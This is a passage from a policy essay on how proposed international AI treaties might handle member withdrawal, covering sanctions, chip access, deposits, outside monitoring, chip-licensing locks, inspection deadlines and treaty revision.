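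Past cases give this idea limited support. Russia and China refused to recognise even the UN sanctions that snapback restored on Iran. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that sanctions did not stop North Korea. They cite the June 2025 strikes on Iran as a precedent for military action, but the IAEA lost track of Iran's most sensitive uranium afterwards. The draft's legal basis is also doubtful, because Article 51 of the UN Charter recognises a right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs", and a training run is not obviously an armed attack. Against the United States or China, a promise to bomb data centres would risk nuclear war and might not be believed.

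Losing access to chips would be a less violent penalty. Under Scher and colleagues' proposal, members would normally approve chip sales to one another and refuse sales to outsiders. Members could also stop outsiders from renting chips in their data centres or using their AI models. Even members would need the Executive Council's consent to sell chipmaking equipment to one another, since a country might join, build its own chip industry and then leave. The Council could also limit yearly chip production so that no country could stockpile chips for an exit.

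Members can enforce such rules with ordinary export controls, and the supply chain has few suppliers. Iran's dependence on Russian fuel for Bushehr shows how continuing supplies can make membership valuable. But a supplier must be willing to stop deliveries, and a country can prepare for the loss. China already makes some of its own AI chips, and the United States would cut off others more than itself. The penalty would work best against countries that host data centres with imported chips.

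Shared benefits could also discourage a state from leaving if it would lose them on exit. Miotti's draft has members work in good faith to distribute the benefits of safe AI, but it doesn't specify what a departing state would lose. The benefits would need to arrive continuously, for example as access to medical AI on computers that other members control. If members instead handed over a copy of the model, the state could keep using it after leaving. One objection is that people in poorer countries might lose useful services because of a government decision they had no part in.

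Each member could deposit money or other assets with a trusted holder in advance, and would forfeit them by leaving while the agreement was still in force. In the bargaining model, the deposit would work like an assured penalty. The member would also have already handed over the money, whereas Russia gained leverage in the Council of Europe by withholding its dues.

Neither draft's withdrawal article includes a deposit, but Scher and colleagues mention a similar arrangement in which members could place important AI infrastructure in third countries, which could confiscate or destroy it if the owner left. This requires no new technology, but it does require a holder that both the United States and China trust and that would carry out the forfeiture under pressure. A country holding their chips would also gain its own exit threat. A money deposit large enough to matter to a superpower that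 expected to win an AI race might be too large for its legislature to approve.

### Reducing the harm from an exit

Some duties can continue after a state leaves a treaty. The strongest precedent is the sunset clauses of investment treaties, which last ten to twenty years according to Helfer's *Flexibility in International Agreements*. An AI agreement could similarly keep inspectors at data centres that a state had equipped while it was a member. The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which no nuclear-armed state has joined, can delay the exit itself. Finke notes that a state at war when its withdrawal notice expires remains bound until the conflict ends. A similar rule in an AI agreement could delay an exit until inspectors had finished any open investigation.

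Duties that continue after withdrawal need someone willing to enforce them. Investors can take an arbitration award to courts in countries where the state has assets, but the International Criminal Court could use Article 127 to bring Duterte to trial only because a later Philippine government cooperated. A government that left an AI agreement to train a dangerous model could expel the inspectors as soon as it left. The continuing duty would then mainly strengthen the legal case for a response, so it is most useful when combined with a measure the state cannot easily refuse.

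An agreement could use monitoring from outside a member's territory. Scher and colleagues would forbid members to interfere with one another's satellites and other intelligence equipment or to hide what that equipment is meant to observe, a rule they take from American and Soviet arms treaties. A site with more than 10,000 H100-class chips usually covers a large area, gives off a lot of heat and needs its own electrical substation. Sales records can show how many chips a country bought, and an offer of asylum may encourage its engineers to report secret projects. These methods already exist. For example, American satellites found the suspected waste stores at Yongbyon without North Korea's consent.

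Satellites could not enforce the cap itself, though. If an H100 performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second and achieves 40 per cent of that in training, a thousand of them would reach 10²⁴ operations in about 29 days. The chips would draw only about 0.7 megawatts, and the site would be a tenth the size of those that Scher and colleagues describe as visible. Satellites also cannot show whether a large data centre is training a new model or running an old one. Outside monitoring is better suited to detecting a project many times larger than the cap, which is also the kind that would worry the other members most.

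In theory, the most powerful device is a chip that stops working unless other countries keep approving its use. Scher and colleagues suggest, as an option outside their draft, that makers build a lock into every new AI chip. Several members would have to renew the chip's licence, so if a state left, its chips would stop working when their licences expired. They also mention switches that would let the United States and China permanently shut down each other's clusters. A government could block a shutdown signal by disconnecting its chips from the outside world, but this wouldn't defeat the licence, because disconnected chips couldn't receive renewals.

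If such locks worked, a state that left would have few working chips, so it would gain less by leaving and do much less harm to the others. But the technology isn't ready. Scher and colleagues think that current chips probably have security flaws that would let their owners bypass remote controls, and that the security features available now would not stop a determined government. A state that had left could work on the chips in its own laboratories for as long as it liked. Older chips without locks would also remain usable. Finke, whose proposal would benefit from such controls, assumes that members do not have them.

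Even if the locks were reliable, members would have to decide who could refuse a renewal. If any one member could refuse, it could shut down another country's hospitals or banks in a quarrel over trade. If refusal required everyone's agreement, the departing state's allies could keep its chips running. Nuclear history offers no close test, but North Korea's cutting of IAEA seals in 2002 shows the risk of relying on equipment held by the state it is meant to restrain.

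### When a state restricts inspectors but stays

Iran kept its membership while reducing inspectors' access for years, and the IAEA Statute set no deadline for the Board to act. An AI agreement could treat denied access as a breach after a fixed period, without requiring proof that the state was hiding anything.

Scher and colleagues propose that a member accused of a violation must acknowledge the complaint within 36 hours and answer it within five days, half the time the Chemical Weapons Convention allows. If inspectors can't confirm what a group of chips is doing, the owner would have to switch the chips off and let inspectors verify that they stay off. This rule addresses the main weakness in the Iranian case, where uncertainty grew while Iran kept its material and equipment.

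However, the draft sets no deadline for the Executive Council to decide on a violation, and the 24 hours for opening a suspected site start only once the Council has agreed on an inspection. A better default, modeled on snapback, could be to treat denied access as a breach after, say, seven days unless members voted to excuse it, with no veto for the accused state. Members could use electricity meters and visits, both available now, to check compliance with an order to power down.

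The main objection to a strict deadline is that it could turn a small dispute into an exit while the enforcers still have a lot of inspection access to lose. The automatic response should therefore begin with the disputed building or cluster and become harsher only if the state keeps refusing. The agreement should also make an exception for real danger, such as air raids, although the state could still switch off its chips and send a written report.

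### Temporary exemptions and regular revision

A member may need temporary relief from one duty without wanting to leave. Trade treaties have long allowed such relief. Helfer reports that governments used a clause in the old General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade 150 times between 1950 and 1994 to raise barriers temporarily when imports seriously injured their industries. They were supposed to compensate the exporters or face retaliation, but both became rare. Governments increasingly relied on rules that required them to prove exceptional circumstances and let others challenge their claims before a tribunal.

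Human rights treaties also let states suspend some rights in an emergency. Helfer cites research finding that stable democracies with strong courts are the most likely to use these clauses and usually explain what they are suspending and for how long. Another study found that autocratic governments increased abuses during declared emergencies, including abuses of rights they were never allowed to suspend. An exemption may therefore relieve pressure to leave a treaty if a country's courts can police its use, but governments may use it to excuse abuses if the courts can't.

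A useful exemption in an AI agreement might postpone a visit to a military data centre for thirty days while its large clusters stayed off. Scher and colleagues suggest a more permanent accommodation, with less physical access to sensitive sites and more automated checks. An exemption from the training cap would be much riskier because it would be harder to reverse than a tariff increase. A country cannot easily get rid of a dangerous model that others have copied, or forget what it learned by training one.

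Regular revision can help when the rules no longer fit the technology. Miotti proposes reviewing the thresholds at least once a year, while Scher and colleagues provide for a conference every three years and faster changes to technical definitions. Finke would create an organisation to propose conditions under which members could safely raise the cap, perhaps after advances in safety research. Members would have to approve those conditions within the first five years.

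The postal union's agreement on new rates supports this approach, but the NPT's review conferences, which require consensus, have failed three times in a row. A fixed term can also create a new threat. Under Finke's plan, the agreement could end if members failed to agree on the conditions or on an extension, so a government could demand concessions by refusing to renew. Japan had more of this power under the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which limited warships. The notice it gave in December 1934 ended the treaty for every member two years later. An AI agreement would be less exposed to such threats if its limits continued automatically until members agreed to relax them, although governments wanting more powerful AI would complain that they were trapped.

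### Hard exit and the willingness to join

Each device that makes leaving harder also gives a government a reason not to join. Helfer adds that members can end up breaking the rules if leaving is very hard, while easy exit discourages them from investing in cooperation. Governments might also join but accept only shallow duties, such as reporting large training runs with no cap on them. Richardson and Stähler's model suggests that drafters should not try to eliminate the risk of exit altogether. However, the model has only two countries, which know each other's circumstances, and it assumes that an exit causes no catastrophe.

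Smaller states may have the strongest objection to limits on withdrawal. *Insuring the weak*, by Daßler, Heinkelmann-Wild and Huysmans, describes the right to leave as insurance for states that others can outvote. Among organisations created between 1945 and 2014, they found exit clauses more often where members decided by majority or weighted votes than where each had a veto. They also note that powerful members may moderate their demands because others could leave, so an exit right can matter even if nobody uses it or threatens to.

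Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, the Executive Council can amend the agreement by consensus among its own members. This is a serious problem because a country outside the Council could face new duties it had never accepted, and would have to give up its chips to escape them. Drafters could reduce the problem by giving ordinary members a vote on amendments, or by letting a state that rejected an amendment leave on easier terms. The second solution would need limits, because a state might object to a minor change as an excuse to leave.

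Investment treaties show that governments will sometimes bind themselves in order to bind a partner. In Huikuri and Shim's data on 2,536 treaties, democracies that exported capital agreed to longer commitments when the importing country was less democratic, although the same terms applied to both sides. The American government might likewise agree to make it hard for itself to leave an AI agreement if that was necessary to hold China to the cap. However, Huikuri and Shim found no such pattern among autocratic exporters, and a government risks much less by locking itself into an investment treaty than by giving up the chance to build more powerful AI.

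The exit terms governments would accept depend largely on how dangerous they think AI is. Finke expects governments that believe more strongly in the danger to care less about preserving their sovereignty. Scher and colleagues accept that the political will for their agreement does not yet exist, and outline a path from voluntary disclosures to binding limits. Exit terms could become stricter in the same gradual way. A state would give up little by accepting satellite observation or a rule against suspended notices, while deposits and licensed chips would require much more trust. But if the agreement starts with lenient terms, states may refuse to move to the stricter stages while their AI continues to improve.
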